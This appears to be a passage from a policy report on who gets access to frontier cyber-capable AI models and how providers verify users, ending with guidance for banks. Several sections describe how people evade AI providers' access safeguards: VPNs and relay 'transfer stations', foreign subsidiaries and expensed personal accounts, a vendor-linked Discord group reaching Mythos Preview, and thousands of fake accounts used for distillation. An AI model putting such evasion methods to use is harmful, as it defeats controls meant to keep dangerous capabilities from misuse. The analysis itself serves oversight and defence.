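Whether participation is voluntary is harder to judge. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own limit as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. OpenAI had a legal right to refuse, but it had strong commercial reasons to agree. The government had forced its main rival's models offline two weeks before, and OpenAI wanted permission for a wider release soon.

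The prediction about Gold Eagle has less support. It rests on unnamed sources, and the White House's description of the clearinghouse doesn't include such a task. A connection is plausible because officials who divide up scanning work need to know who has which model, and they might then want a say in who gets the next one. Gold Eagle may have taken on that role privately, but the procedures developers have published since July don't list it as a step in getting access.

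Axios reported on 3 August that the framework the White House completed that month was expected to cover which trusted partners would get early access. A day later, after officials had gone through the text with companies, Axios reported that it was still unclear who would qualify and whether foreign governments could.

Customers were no better informed. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies were seeking trusted-partner status without knowing how the government grants it. The article said the status might be one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America". The White House does not appear to have published a procedure since then.

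### Staged releases since August

Google has chosen its own first users while cooperating with the government. In early September it opened the Fairwind Program, which gives selected organisations early access to its models for cyber defence. On 30 September it released a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that outside Google only Fairwind members could use it, and that they received a version without the usual limits on cyber work. The programme had more than 650 members by then.

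Riley also reported that Google was taking part in the government's voluntary process for access before release. Officials may therefore have tested Argon before Fairwind members got it, which is the sequence the executive order describes. But Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes Google as choosing the members itself. Google reviews the applications, runs background checks and sets the conditions, and the page mentions no government approval.

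Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger model, followed in late October. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a select group of cyber defenders had it for about two weeks before Google began a wider release on 10 November. Consumers could then use it with a subscription starting at $100 a month. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) lists developers, businesses, scientists and consumers as its users.

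Anthropic divides access by what each model will do, rather than giving some customers the same model earlier. Fable 5.2 is open to the public, while Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations in Anthropic's verification programmes. Mythos 5.1 was also limited to a small set of vetted organisations. Anthropic has set no date for a general release of Mythos 5.2.

Organisations can also use the model's skill without being on any list. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced on 21 August that customers with an Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. The customer receives a description of each flaw, ratings of its severity and the model's confidence, and a suggested fix, but can't ask the model for anything else, such as a working exploit. Anthropic is also helping security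 companies build Mythos 5 into their own products on the same principle. These products make the choice of partners less important for an organisation that mainly wants to find flaws in its own code, but they don't help a team that needs to prove an attack would work.

It is unclear who chose the first users of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, or whether officials saw the names. Astra, the main GPT-6 model, was already among the rivals that Google compared with Argon in September. Anthropic's comparison of cybersecurity scores lists GPT-6 Cyber separately, which suggests that OpenAI still keeps its most permissive cyber model apart from its general one.

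| Model | Start of limited access | First users | Who chose them | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | About 20 partners | OpenAI, with government approval of each one | 9 July |
| Mythos 5, after the export order | 26 June | More than 100 US organisations | Commerce, apparently from Anthropic's partners | None; Fable 5 is the public version |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October | A select group of cyber defenders | Apparently Google | 10 November |
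| Mythos 5.2 | Autumn | Vetted cyber defenders and life scientists | Anthropic | None; Fable 5.2 is the public version |

### Possible criteria

Developers and officials have mostly favoured organisations that run critical infrastructure. Flynn (2026) says in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that Google gave priority to governments, to operators in fields such as healthcare, energy and finance, and to the companies behind core technology platforms. Anthropic said in August that it was expanding Glasswing with the government's help, focusing on those who protect "critically important infrastructure".

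An attack on a hospital can kill people, but the organisations most in need of protection can't always use the model. A rural hospital writes little software and may have no security team. If it had Mythos 5, it might find a flaw in a scanner's control program that only the manufacturer could repair, so it would gain more if the manufacturer had the model. The executive order allows access for either the hospital or the manufacturer, since CISA's help for such operators is to include covered models only "where appropriate".

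Another criterion is how much an applicant could help fix software that many others depend on. Project Glasswing began with this idea, and Flynn makes the same argument for technology platforms. A fix to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs the update, while a bank that fixes its own payment software mainly protects itself and its customers.

This criterion probably gives the most protection for each organisation admitted, but it is awkward to apply because volunteers maintain some of the most widely used software. Three people looking after a compression library in their spare time may matter more than a large company, but they can't easily pass a corporate security check. Anthropic has responded by offering $35 million in credits to organisations that help such projects, so the projects can get help without the volunteers necessarily having direct access to Mythos.

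A security record tests whether an applicant can be trusted with the model. Google checks an organisation's security history and its "record of ethical operations". Members must let only their internal security teams use the model, keep track of those employees and not pass access to anyone else. Such requirements make sense as a minimum but work badly for ranking applicants, since a company with a spotless record may have little software worth checking.

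Commerce used nationality as the deciding criterion on 26 June, when it cleared only US organisations. A company's nationality is quick to establish, and the criterion suits a control that rests on export law. But it is a poor guide to who can help. A German company may maintain software that runs in American power stations, and Americans would be safer if it found the flaws first. Commerce didn't apply the criterion strictly, since it let the cleared organisations' foreign employees use Mythos 5.

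Whatever the criteria, the risk of misuse grows with the number of organisations on the list. If each organisation independently has a 0.5% chance per year of letting somebody misuse the model, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is 1 − 0.995^n for n organisations. That is about 10% for 20 organisations, 39% for 100 and 96% for 650. These are not estimates of the actual programmes' risk, because the 0.5% is invented and the programmes differ in their models and safeguards. But they help explain why a cautious official might want to argue over every name, and why a programme as large as Google's has to rely on monitoring and on being able to cut off a member quickly.

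A sensible procedure would set a minimum security standard, then rank the applicants that met it by how many other people their repairs would protect. Infrastructure operators with their own software and engineers would still rank high. Other operators would do better to rely on their suppliers, or on a product that returns only findings and fixes.

### Objections and replies

The order's critics worried early on that officials could use access to reward friends or punish opponents. WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning of "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology also warned against turning the order into a political or arbitrary punishment.

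The worry about political abuse was reasonable, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when Commerce restricted its models. Officials did, however, give a security reason for the restriction, lift it within three weeks, and ask OpenAI to limit its model too. Those actions make a simple vendetta against Anthropic less likely, but they are weak evidence of how officials treat companies seeking access. There is no public case of officials keeping a company off a list for political reasons, though such a case would be hard to detect when neither the names nor the reasons are published. Giving each rejected applicant a short written explanation would make abuse harder without revealing anything about a model.

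Apart from the reasons officials have given for keeping the framework secret, one argument for not naming partners is that a published list would show hackers which companies to break into to get access to the model. The developers don't seem very worried about this. Anthropic named its launch partners in April, and Google displays the logos of some Fairwind members. Even without naming partners, the government could publish its criteria. Google's published conditions show that this is possible, at least in outline, and they don't help an attacker much.

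The complaint about established companies is stronger for some models than for others. Stan made it about developers, but customers have a similar problem. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest security companies, belong to Fairwind, so they could use Argon before the public. A start-up competing with them could not, unless Google had admitted it too.

The usual reply is that large security companies protect more people, and that their advantage doesn't last. That is fair for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which reached the public in about two weeks, but much weaker for the Mythos models. Some of Anthropic's partners have had direct access to those since April, apart from the interruption in June, so a new security company still waiting for approval has missed eight months of experience with them. Claude Security has narrowed the gap since August, but a list of flaws isn't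 enough for a company that sells penetration tests (authorised attacks on a customer's systems).

Some supporters of the administration object to the delay itself. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test. David Sacks, who had defended the June export order, called this "concerning" and warned against getting bogged down in rules that other countries would ignore, according to The Next Web. A two-week delay is a modest inconvenience for a defender if officials use the time to find a serious fault, but it has little benefit if they only argue about which organisations to name.

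### What an applicant can do now

The developers have published several routes to access:

- A security team can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for Mythos 5.2, or for fewer restrictions on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Life scientists have a separate programme.
- An organisation with a Claude Enterprise plan can use Claude Security without joining either programme. An administrator turns it on, a user selects the code to scan, and a person has to approve each fix. The scans now run on Mythos 5.2.
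- A company that makes security products can register its interest in building Mythos into them.
- A Google Cloud customer can ask its account team about Fairwind. Other organisations have to become customers first.
- OpenAI gives verified defenders its more permissive cyber models through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, according to Claw Times.

The government has not published a comparable route into its own trusted-partner scheme. The following account is therefore inferred from how officials and developers have behaved, and it could be wrong for the next model.

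The developer is probably the best first contact for an organisation seeking access. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had the customers and told officials which ones were taking part. Commerce seems to have worked from Anthropic's existing partners. An infrastructure operator could also ask CISA for help with security tools. CISA may offer useful advice or an introduction, but the order doesn't give it the power to name trusted partners.

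An application is likely to do better if it identifies the software the organisation would check, who else depends on that software, and who would repair the flaws. For example, a water company might have written the program that controls its pumps and supplied it to 30 other utilities. Citing those utilities would help its application more than citing the company's size. The application should also name a small internal team and show that the organisation can record what each member does, as Google already requires.

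Trusted partners may also take on obligations. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, advises companies to engage carefully because the government may ask them for sensitive information and continuing collaboration. Before signing, an applicant should ask what it must disclose, for how long, and whether its access depends on government approval or only on the developer's. If government approval is required and officials later withdraw it, the developer may be unable to restore access.

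## Checking who the user is

Access controls apply to people or companies, but the provider of a hosted model deals with accounts. It can see an email address, a payment method, the request and the internet address it comes from. It has to use these to work out whether the user is an approved bank, a subsidiary of a Chinese company or an engineer on a temporary visa. Often only the customer knows, so providers have to trust customers to do part of the checking.

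### The customer's identity

Anthropic uses a contractor called Persona to check some users' identities, for example before giving them certain capabilities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the user shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card to a camera and may have to take a live selfie. Photocopies and digital IDs aren't accepted. Organisations that apply to Anthropic's cyber programme also supply a legal name, address and registration number. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI may ask companies to complete a similar "Know Your Business" check before it decides whether they are suitable.

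The check usually takes a person less than five minutes, but 12,000 employees taking five minutes each would need 1,000 hours in total. Some honest users fail because of a blurry photo or an expired document. Providers also make mistakes. OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process, then removed access from the affected individuals, apologised, and invited them to reapply without promising approval. Its support staff can't overrule a failed check or explain why it failed.

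Dishonest users can use someone else's identity. In 2025 OpenAI let each ID verify only one organisation every 90 days, Business Standard reported, so verifying 100 false organisations at once would have taken 100 IDs. But *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which summarises research by the think tank ChinaTalk, describes a market in which middlemen hijack identities and resell access to American models in China. Claude can cost as little as 10% of the usual price there. An ID check raises the middlemen's costs, but their customers never have to take one.

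A hostile state could also apply openly. *The Gatekeeper is in Washington; the Gates are in the City* (Wright, 2026) argues that it could set up a defensive consultancy in an approved country, hire certified staff and pass every check, because the checks examine paperwork, not intent. Anthropic has since published stricter requirements for offensive work. A small testing firm without other credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. These requirements would stop an opportunist, but an intelligence service could meet them given time. To catch that kind of applicant, a provider has to rely on monitoring customers after approving them.

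### Ownership and headquarters

A company can identify itself truthfully and still belong to someone the rule is meant to exclude. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled from places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China, wherever those companies operate. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says this includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. Anthropic's reason was that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even through a foreign subsidiary. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the policy as the first of its kind from an American AI company.

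The ownership percentage is hard to apply when one company owns another through a third. Suppose a company in Hangzhou owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in London. Multiplying the shares gives the Hangzhou company 36% of the London firm, which is below the limit. But the Hangzhou company controls the holding company, which controls the London firm. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to count these indirect shares, although its general ban on companies under Chinese control would probably cover the London firm anyway. The headquarters test in the November 2026 chip rule doesn't use percentages, but someone still has to identify the parent company.

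The policy has been hard to enforce. In July 2026, The Free Press Journal summarised a Financial Times investigation which found that the Chinese company Ant Financial had given employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. According to OODA Loop, the employees reached the accounts through Ant's intranet. The Singapore entity is a real company, so it would have passed a check that only verified its identity.

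ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly let engineers claim personal Claude subscriptions as expenses. The customer is then an individual, so Anthropic has no company ownership to trace. According to the Free Press Journal, this broke Anthropic's terms but neither American nor Chinese law. Evaders therefore risk little more than having Anthropic find and close their accounts.

### The location of use

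Users can easily disguise the rough location given by their internet address. A virtual private network (VPN) passes their connection through a computer somewhere else, and ByteDance's engineers reportedly used one. Other users in China go through "transfer stations", services that relay their requests through somebody else's overseas account.

Anthropic looks for further clues, including the time zone set on the user's computer. A computer set to Beijing time that connects from a Los Angeles address warrants further checks. But an American consultant home from a trip might produce the same mismatch, and an evader can change the setting in seconds. A provider will cut off some honest customers if it acts on every such clue, and will miss most of the evasion if it waits for certainty.

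Companies are easier to check, because their staff usually connect through known networks. By default, OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber through its programming interface only from internet addresses on an approved list. This makes a stolen password much less useful outside the customer's network. But the address doesn't show where an employee is. A programmer in London who connects through a bank's New York network will appear to be in New York. The bank can tell from its own records where the programmer is, so a provider that wants to enforce a location rule has to make the bank apply it.

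### The nationality of each employee

An identity check doesn't establish whether someone is a foreign person in the legal sense. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which generally don't prove citizenship. Even a passport isn't enough, because an engineer with a French passport may also have a green card, and green card holders aren't foreign persons. To apply the rule correctly, a provider would need immigration documents for a large share of its users and would have to update its records whenever someone's status changed. Anthropic had no such records in June, so it switched off both models for everyone.

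An employer is better placed to check who its users are. The bank's personnel department has probably seen most of the necessary documents, because US employers must confirm that new staff are entitled to work. The bank would still have to match those records to accounts, and it would know much less about contractors, whose documents another company holds. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to record which users, business units and countries had access to a restricted model, when access stopped and what replaced it.

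Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists citizenship among the published requirements for its cyber programme, so another letter like the one in June would probably cause the same problem.

### Resellers, contractors and shared accounts

A provider may know its customer well and still not know who is using the model. When a company reaches Claude through a cloud service, its account is with the cloud company, and Anthropic has to link that account to an organisation it has verified. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, requires Amazon customers to enter their 12-digit account number and then complete a set-up step in that account to show that they control it. This check covers only customers who apply. The Financial Times found that some Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had reached Claude through cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure.

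Cloud services can also lack a feature that the checks depend on. By default, Anthropic requires people to review the requests that automated systems flag, but Amazon's Bedrock doesn't yet allow this. So for now, only organisations exempt from data retention can use the cyber programme on Bedrock.

Anthropic requires its customers to get separate approval for each service that passes the model's abilities on to their own customers. A security firm's staff can use Claude to examine a client's systems, but the client must receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A firm can also build a defensive product on Claude if its users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI forbids any use of its cyber programme for customers or other outsiders and directs companies with such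 plans to a separate partner programme.

Inside a company, the weak point is often an API key, a long password that lets a program use the model. Anyone who copies the key can use the model too. Anthropic therefore makes members of its cyber programme replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 its basic tier will not allow keys. Companies will have to use short-lived credentials instead and rework any tool that relies on a permanent key.

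Contracts shift the remaining risk to the customer. OpenAI's terms make a company responsible for everything done with its approved credentials and forbid it from sharing them. If a breach of the terms harms somebody else, the company must cover OpenAI's costs without the usual limit on its liability. These terms give the company a strong reason to watch its staff, but they don't help OpenAI notice a breach.

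Greenberg Traurig recommend checking the names that internal tools use to call a model, and which model they switch to when the first is unavailable, to catch requests the tools send automatically. Otherwise, a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model.

### The verified cyber programmes

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak (also called Trusted Access for Cyber) combine several of these checks. Approved users get fewer refusals when they do security work, such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable. Both companies ask for more proof before permitting more dangerous work.

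| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main checks | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check, account security | No default limit |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Also evidence of past testing work, staff background checks, company-controlled devices | 75 |
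| Anthropic Specialized Access | Testing critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Also proof of authority to test such systems, review with the US government | 25 |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Defensive work | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check; physical security key for individuals | None published |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification, single sign-on | None published |

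Approval takes longer for the higher tiers. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access, because it reviews each of these applications in depth with the US government. To qualify for Specialized Access, even a bank that runs part of the payment system has to show what authorised work it can't do with Red Team Access.

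The caps on users make the other checks more practical, because a company can look into 75 people much more carefully than 12,000. But an organisation can exceed its cap by accident, because every administrator on Anthropic's developer console takes up a place. An organisation that exceeds its cap loses the special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. With a cap of 75, a company with 70 testers and six other administrators would be one over, and all 70 testers would lose access.

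OpenAI divides its programme by model as well as by task. Members of Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the standard safeguards still apply when they use the newer GPT-6.2 models. They would need Daybreak Red to get fewer refusals on those. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. Access is off until an administrator turns it on for particular people or projects. OpenAI reported that participants have included US Bank.

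Individual members of Daybreak must also have a physical security key, a small device that a thief can't copy over the internet. Those without one go back to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The key protects well against stolen passwords, but a member can still log in with it and deliberately pass the model's answers to an outsider.

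### An example with 12,000 users

A rule's effect depends heavily on which of these facts it uses. For example, an imaginary American bank has 12,000 people with accounts on a frontier model. Of the 8,500 in the United States, 7,000 are citizens, 900 are permanent residents and 600 have temporary visas. Another 2,000 work in London, 1,000 in India and 500 in Hong Kong.

The government might apply one of three rules, and the count depends on a few assumptions:

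- A foreign-person rule bars every foreign person, wherever they are. None of the 600 visa holders is a refugee or other protected person, and all 3,500 overseas staff are foreign persons.
- A US-location rule allows use only inside the United States. Nobody is travelling.
- A headquarters rule bars companies whose head office or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. It treats the bank's overseas offices as part of an American company.

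| Group | Users | Foreign-person rule | US-location rule | Headquarters rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens in the United States | 7,000 | Keep access | Keep access | Keep access |
| Permanent residents | 900 | Keep access | Keep access | Keep access |
| Visa holders | 600 | Lose access | Keep access | Keep access |
| London | 2,000 | Lose access | Lose access | Keep access |
| India | 1,000 | Lose access | Lose access | Keep access |
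| Hong Kong | 500 | Lose access | Lose access | Keep access |
| **Total losing access** | **12,000** | **4,100 (34%)** | **3,500 (29%)** | **0** |

The first two rules differ only in their effect on the 600 visa holders. To find those 600, the bank has to establish the status of all 8,500 people in its American offices. Excluding them could also hurt the bank disproportionately if many are programmers or security engineers. An official who chooses the foreign-person rule should have a reason to think these 600 are riskier than their 7,900 colleagues, because the bank hired and vetted them all the same way.

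If 5% of the overseas staff were American citizens or permanent residents, 175 of them would keep access under the foreign-person rule, and the number losing access would fall to 3,925. Those 175 would still have lost access under the June letter, because it restricted foreign destinations as well as foreign persons. Under the location rule, if 2% of the American staff were abroad on a given day, another 170 people would lose access until they returned.

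The headquarters rule is by far the easiest to apply, since the provider checks one company instead of 12,000 people. Who gets access depends on how the rule treats subsidiaries. If the 500 people in Hong Kong worked for a separate company with its own head office there, and the rule counted Hong Kong as part of China, they could lose access. The rule also wouldn't stop a spy on the bank's London staff from getting access, so the bank would have to catch the spy itself.

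### Banks and their Hong Kong staff

Whatever the government decides, the bank's 500 Hong Kong users should not have Claude, because Anthropic doesn't offer it there. For some time, American banks seem not to have read their contracts as excluding Hong Kong. Goldman Sachs staff there used Claude through the firm's internal AI platform until spring 2026. The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says* reports that Goldman consulted Anthropic, adopted a strict reading of its contract and removed access. Gemini and ChatGPT stayed on the platform. Anthropic said it had never officially "supported" Claude in Hong Kong.

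JPMorganChase followed in June, blocking its Hong Kong staff from using Claude (Crosman, 2026, *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*). The bank removed Claude from its list of approved tools there because of licensing terms, according to *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had trusted the bank enough to make it a launch partner for Mythos Preview, but that trust did not determine where the bank's employees could use Anthropic's products.

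An internal platform probably explains part of the delay. When thousands of employees reach a model through the bank's own software, the provider may see only requests from the bank's servers. Anthropic could have asked Goldman where its users were, but may have had no easy way to find out for itself.

Now Finance's *加密貨幣交易所OKX禁駐港員工使用Claude*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in early August the cryptocurrency exchange OKX stopped giving Claude to staff who were in Hong Kong or travelling through China, after its company account was suspended. OKX acknowledged that some Hong Kong staff might not have complied with Anthropic's location policy, and said it would send their requests to other models where necessary. It has since regained the account. If one office's use did cause the suspension, use by the invented bank's 500 people in Hong Kong could make their 11,500 colleagues lose access too.

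Goldman and JPMorganChase, both American companies, removed access after reviewing their terms, while Ant reportedly kept its access by going through Singapore. Wright makes a similar complaint about British banks, calling the restrictions "entirely porous to state-backed adversaries" but absolute for compliance departments. "Entirely" is too strong, since Anthropic finds and bans some evaders, but the burden falls most reliably on companies that obey the restrictions.

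### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

The best-known failure began on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private group on the messaging service Discord gained access to the model that day. The group was not among the organisations Anthropic had chosen, but one member's job at an outside contractor helped it get in. Tech Brew (2026) wrote that the incident raised questions about how well a limited release works.

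Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the problem had spread beyond that vendor or affected its core systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), says that Anthropic reported revoking the access.

A stricter check on Project Glasswing's members would not have prevented this, because the group didn't apply as a customer or pose as one. The contractor apparently had a real connection to Anthropic's work, and an identity check would have confirmed it. Limiting what each vendor's staff could access and looking for unexpected users would have been more useful. Anthropic's later rules for customers, such as short-lived keys and company-controlled devices, address the same kind of weakness, but the published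 requirements don't cover Anthropic's own vendors.

### Distillation through many accounts

Distillation takes many requests, which the people doing it can spread over many accounts. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had done this in mid-June, using thousands of fake accounts to exchange tens of millions of messages with Claude. With 5,000 accounts and 20 million exchanges, for example, each account would have averaged 4,000, which a busy programmer's automated tools might also produce. No single account needs to look suspicious, so the provider has to notice that the accounts behave alike.

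On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

Chinese officials had reportedly already defended distillation as standard practice in talks in July. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) also reports disagreement over how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

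The Chinese defence is a fair description of the technique, which American developers also use on their own models, but it doesn't excuse thousands of fake accounts, if Anthropic is right about them. Checks on small cyber programmes do little to help a government stop distillation, because the campaign Anthropic described relied on a large supply of ordinary accounts, for which providers require much less proof of identity.

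## How a US bank gets access and keeps it

The government urged the largest American banks to use Mythos Preview two months before it restricted the later Mythos 5. The banks' experience since then shows what a bank must do once it has such a model, and how much work stops if it loses access.

### The warning of 7 April

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank chiefs to the Treasury at short notice. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase couldn't attend. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the whole financial system and unrelated to the administration's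 quarrel with Anthropic. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting in a television interview.

The officials described no specific threat to any bank. They told the executives to take the model seriously and run it against their own systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Payments were one reason for the concern. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that advanced models had increased banks' fears of an outage that would stop them sending money. Banks settle many payments through Federal Reserve systems, so a bank could repair all its own software and still be unable to make those payments if the Federal Reserve's systems failed.

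### What the large banks found

JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic had named as a partner, but within a week Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were also testing Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's sources. The sources didn't name Wells Fargo, but it may still have had access.

The banks have disclosed very little about the results. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that several banks had set up secretive teams for the work and that many were mapping threats directly with the intelligence agencies. The speed at which the model moved through code had alarmed some executives, but after several weeks of testing, some of that panic had turned into "a long to-do list". Dimon said he thought JPMorganChase had "hundreds of people doing it full time".

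No large bank seems to have published how many flaws it found or how serious they were, so outsiders can't tell whether Mythos found a way into a payment system or mostly routine mistakes. The banks have good reason to keep these details secret while the flaws remain unfixed. Dimon's figure suggests the model leaves people with a lot of work, but the figure covers preparation with other banks and suppliers as well as the bank's own repairs.

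The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, postponed some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks to give them time for this work. People familiar with the decision told Noonan and colleagues that examiners were still in contact with the banks and that a delay didn't mean less oversight. The pause probably freed some engineers from answering examiners' questions, but it also meant supervisors might learn of some weaknesses later.

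In September the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) said they had seen no material effect on the financial sector from current cyber threats, according to eWeek's *Fed Warns AI Can Chain Cyber Exploits* (2026). Their statement is reassuring about attacks up to then, but it doesn't show how many of the banks' flaws were fixed.

### The Federal Reserve's own access

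The Federal Reserve itself did not have Mythos Preview for at least three months after giving the warning. Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, told a Senate committee on 15 July that he was still asking for it. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). He had also asked for other new models and for other institutions to be given access.

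The OCC was running its own trial of Mythos by May, according to one of Noonan and colleagues' sources. The Treasury was also seeking access a week after the meeting, according to Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model*. The government had apparently told banks to use Mythos without arranging access for their supervisors.

Nobody has publicly confirmed whether the Federal Reserve has access now, and it declined to comment in July. Its September cybersecurity report credited outside researchers, not its own testing, with showing that frontier models can find unknown flaws and link them into an attack. By November its staff were preparing for several possible effects of AI, including attacks on critical infrastructure, according to *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026). Neither fact shows whether the Federal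 Reserve has access. It may well have gained access since July, because the export order has ended and the developers' programmes have grown.

### What community banks have received

American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* reports that small banks had worried about defending themselves while large banks got an early look at Mythos, and that the small banks' trade association thanked the administration for naming community banks in Executive Order 14409. Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had heard the same worry in April and said in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that banks "of all sizes" were concerned about access to the model.

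There is no public evidence that the order has since given community banks direct access to Mythos or a similar model. The order directs agencies to help banks but doesn't oblige developers to give anyone access, and the agencies don't appear to have published how many banks they have helped. A community bank can apply to the developers' verified programmes or buy a scanning product such as Claude Security, as other companies can. Developers provide those routes, so a bank's use of them is little evidence of whether the order has worked.

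Direct access might not help most of these banks much. The OCC supervises 961 banks, of which 695, or 72%, have less than $1 billion in assets, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). A bank of that size usually rents its main software from a core service provider, a company that runs the deposit and loan records of many banks. The bank would gain more if this provider had the model than if the bank had it directly.

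But the bank still has to find out whether the provider has repaired its software. Regulators said in September that core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' checks (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). Regulators also examine important service providers and share the reports with the banks that use those providers, so a community bank should start with that report. It can then ask the provider which models have checked the software, how long serious repairs take, and whether any known serious flaw is still open.

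### Applying and setting up the tests

Before applying, a bank should decide whether a scanning product is enough. If it also needs to prove that an intruder could get from the public website to the payment system, it will need one of the verified programmes. Either way, it should decide who will repair each system it tests, because the findings are of little use otherwise.

PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* suggests that the bank ask the provider what findings it can share from the government's voluntary assessment, and whether a major upgrade will lead to another review. The bank should also check that the version on sale is the one the government tested. It still needs to run its own tests, because a federal assessment doesn't cover what happens when the model is connected to that bank's passwords, customer data and payment software.

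The bank should give access to a small named team, through accounts separate from those for its everyday AI assistant. It should remove members on the day they change jobs. It should also record where each member works and whether each is a foreign person, in case another order depends on those facts.

The tests themselves need an isolated copy of the system. The reason is practical: a frontier model can write a working attack, and a working attack on a live payment system may stop payments or move money. A safe arrangement would look like this:

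1. Engineers copy the program to machines that have no connection to the bank's live systems.
2. They replace customer records with invented ones, and remove real passwords and keys from the code.
3. They allow the machines to connect only to the model's provider, and record every request and command.
4. The model looks for flaws and, where the bank's access permits it, tries to exploit them in the copy.
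5. An engineer repeats each attack in the copy before anyone treats the flaw as real.

Some banks will decide that a few programs are too sensitive to send to a hosted model. They can still review those by hand, or with a weaker model that runs on their own machines.

### Ranking and repairing the flaws

A model may find flaws faster than a bank can repair them. The usual severity score is a poor guide by itself to which flaws to fix first, because it doesn't reflect where the bank uses the program. Suppose the model finds a flaw rated critical in a reporting tool that ten employees can reach, and one rated medium in the login page for business customers. If the second flaw lets an outsider approve a payment, the bank should fix it first.

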